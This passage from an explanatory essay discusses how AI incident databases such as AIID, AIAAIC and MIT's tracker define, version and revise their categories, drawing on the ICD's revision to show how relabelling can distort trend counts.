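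Changing what counts as an incident can affect a database even more than changing its labels. Paeth and colleagues plan to align AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". If only the name changes, counts will stay comparable over time. But if AIID also adopted the OECD's boundary and moved near misses out of its incidents, its incident count would fall.

CSET's first set of labels gives a rough idea of how much a count can fall when the definition of an incident changes. The AI Incident Database's page for that edition lists 41 of the 100 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Under the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, between 41 and 85 would still be incidents, depending on how many of the unclear cases caused harm. The drop would look like an improvement in safety even though the systems had not changed.

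Sidhu and colleagues also worry that schemes that classify incidents by technology can become outdated. A scheme designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Constantly revising the scheme would avoid this but make incident counts harder to compare over time.

GMF, the failure-cause scheme that the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts, has a label for transformers. AIID lists transformers as a probable technology in 33 incidents and convolutional neural networks, an older technique common in image recognition, in 39. Among the technologies that coders considered almost certain, visual object detection and image segmentation were the most common, and transformers weren't in the top five.

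A label for transformers solves only part of the problem. Nearly all chatbots use transformers, so coders could put a huge and varied group of recent incidents under that one label. A category that covers almost everything is as uninformative as "other", but the problem is harder to notice because the category's name sounds precise.

### New names and comparable trends

Abercrombie and colleagues, who developed AIAAIC's harm taxonomy, argue that any scheme for classifying harms from new technology must be flexible, whereas stability is desirable in naming plants and animals. New systems cause harms that no existing category covers well, and existing categories may also need new definitions and groupings. AIAAIC's previous taxonomy was becoming difficult to manage as generative AI and emotion recognition created new risks.

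A fixed list of harms would fail because it would leave new harms without names. Unnamed harms are difficult to search for, and people who have suffered them may not recognise them on a reporting form. But if a live database revised its definitions every week, as AIAAIC's group did during testing, monthly changes in its counts would be impossible to interpret.

One compromise is to keep the broad categories stable and let the narrow ones change. This would work well if, as Abercrombie and colleagues expect, most additions are specific harms rather than new types of harm. The ICD revision provides some support for this approach. The number of deaths classified as chronic and unspecified bronchitis fell by about 60 per cent, but most of the deaths removed from that category went to another within chronic lower respiratory diseases, and the total for that group rose by only 5 per cent.

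The count for influenza and pneumonia fell by 30 per cent because of a new rule about which illness to choose when a death certificate listed several. Broad categories didn't prevent this, because the deaths moved to heart disease, cancer and other distant parts of the classification. AI schemes that allow only one main category have the same weakness. If an editor told coders to put deepfake fraud under misuse rather than misinformation, two broad totals would change even if every definition stayed the same. Changes to coding rules therefore need as much care as changes to categories.

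A scheme can gain categories at either level. MIT added its three types of harm at the top level of its harm scale. Its separate domain taxonomy has grown at the lower level, where Sidhu and colleagues count 24 subdomains, up from the original 23.

Another way to limit the damage is to separate fields that need frequent revision from those that don't. AIAAIC's taxonomy covers harms but not causes, partly so that it doesn't depend on any technology. People will probably still lose money and reputations after engineers stop using transformers. Engineers also need to know which technology was involved, but a database can record that in a separate field and revise it often without interrupting the count of financial harm.

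### Rules for revising a scheme

Keeping the text of the original report matters most, because nobody can relabel a record without it. The General Motors and FDA cases are strong evidence for this. GMF's coders can also comment on the passages they save, so later coders can see the reasons for a label.

Storing full reports is cheap, but most are news articles that belong to publishers, and people named in them may want their details removed. Saving only short passages would reduce both problems. However, those passages would contain only what the first coder thought relevant, and someone looking for a different failure may need the rest of the report.

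Each label should also have a version, a date and the name of its coder, including the model and prompt if software did the work. In the AI Incident Database, for example, the page for CSET's first edition, CSETv0, and the page of charts for CSETv1 both describe their scheme as "the second edition of the CSET incident taxonomy". One of these descriptions is presumably a copying error, but a user could easily cite the wrong definitions.

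Versioning requires only a few extra fields and a list of changes. Editors should also retire old identifiers instead of reusing them. If MIT gave the number 7.3 to a new subdomain, every old record with that number would appear to involve a different kind of failure. No experiment has measured how much versioning helps, but it takes so little work that the missing evidence hardly matters.

The ICD revision also gives a good reason to watch the residual category. ICD-9 put end-stage kidney disease under "All other diseases". Reported deaths from it rose by about 1,900 between 1996 and 1999, but the kidney failure count didn't include them until ICD-10 moved the disease there. Someone who regularly read a sample of the deaths in the residual category could have noticed the growth earlier.

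MIT's causal taxonomy has so few incidents under "Other" that editors could review them for awkward cases in very little time. The domain taxonomy has no such label, so editors would have to look elsewhere. They could start with incidents that the software labelled with low confidence, since the tracker publishes a confidence rating for each incident. They could also check any category that grows unusually large or varied. Some of these checks will turn up vague news stories rather than new kinds of failure.

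Editors also need a test for adding a category, or they will add one after every scandal or wait too long. Librarians use a principle called literary warrant, under which a subject gets a class once people have published enough about it. A database could require, say, ten incidents from at least three systems, and ask two people to independently pick those incidents out of a larger mixed set. If they can't agree on which incidents belong, the new category will probably add more noise than information.

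The evidence for such an entry test is indirect. Many disagreements in coding AI incidents come from the boundaries between categories, but no database has published a comparison of schemes with and without an entry test. Waiting to add categories can also leave large gaps. When Popchanovska and colleagues extended an existing scheme for responses to incidents, the four categories they added accounted for 37 to 42 per cent of the labels.

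The test would take two people about 42 hours in total if each coded 50 incidents at GMF's rate of 20 to 30 minutes for incidents that need new labels. A threshold of ten would also leave the first nine cases without a name. For a rare failure that could kill many people, editors should create the category before the first incident, even if it stays empty for years.

Double coding has the strongest evidence of any of these practices, because the ICD ratios revealed large breaks that readers could have mistaken for real trends. It was also slow, as Anderson and colleagues published their preliminary ratios in May 2001, more than two years after the US began using ICD-10. AI incident databases are small enough to recode faster. If each of AIID's 1,600 incidents took the 3 to 5 minutes that GMF's coders needed when suitable labels existed, one person could recode them all in 80 to 133 hours.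 A less familiar scheme would take longer, and the work would be hard to justify for a minor change of wording.

When a definition changes, the same coder should apply both the old and new versions. Suppose human coders found 40 cases under the old definition, and a language model finds 60 under the new one. The ratio of 1.5 reflects both the new coder and the new definition. If the model also labels the records under the old definition and finds 45, then 5 of the 20 additional cases came from the change of coder and 15 from the change of definition. The same model also has to produce the following year's count, or a change of coder will again affect the comparison.

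Language models could also recode every old record after a revision, which the National Library of Medicine doesn't usually do for new headings. Without recoding, a type of incident can seem to begin when its label was added. The only direct cost of recoding is running the model. Since models make mistakes, people should check a sample from each period rather than one sample overall. A model might easily recognise psychological harm in recent stories about chatbots but miss it in older stories about social media, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't show the difference.

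Recoding old reports can't recover facts they left out. If journalists in 2016 seldom asked whether a victim had suffered psychologically, the recoded count of psychological harm for that year will be too low, however good the model is. A model may also label old cases using facts that weren't in the original reports, because its training data includes later books and articles about them. Instructions to rely only on the supplied text should help, but a person has to compare the labels with the reports to check whether the model followed them.

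If a database overwrites its old labels, researchers can no longer reproduce published figures. It should therefore keep the earlier labels beside the new ones and publish a dated copy of the data with each revision. Some categories would then have two or more trend lines, which is less convenient than one, but where the lines differ, readers would know that the trend depends on how incidents were labeled.
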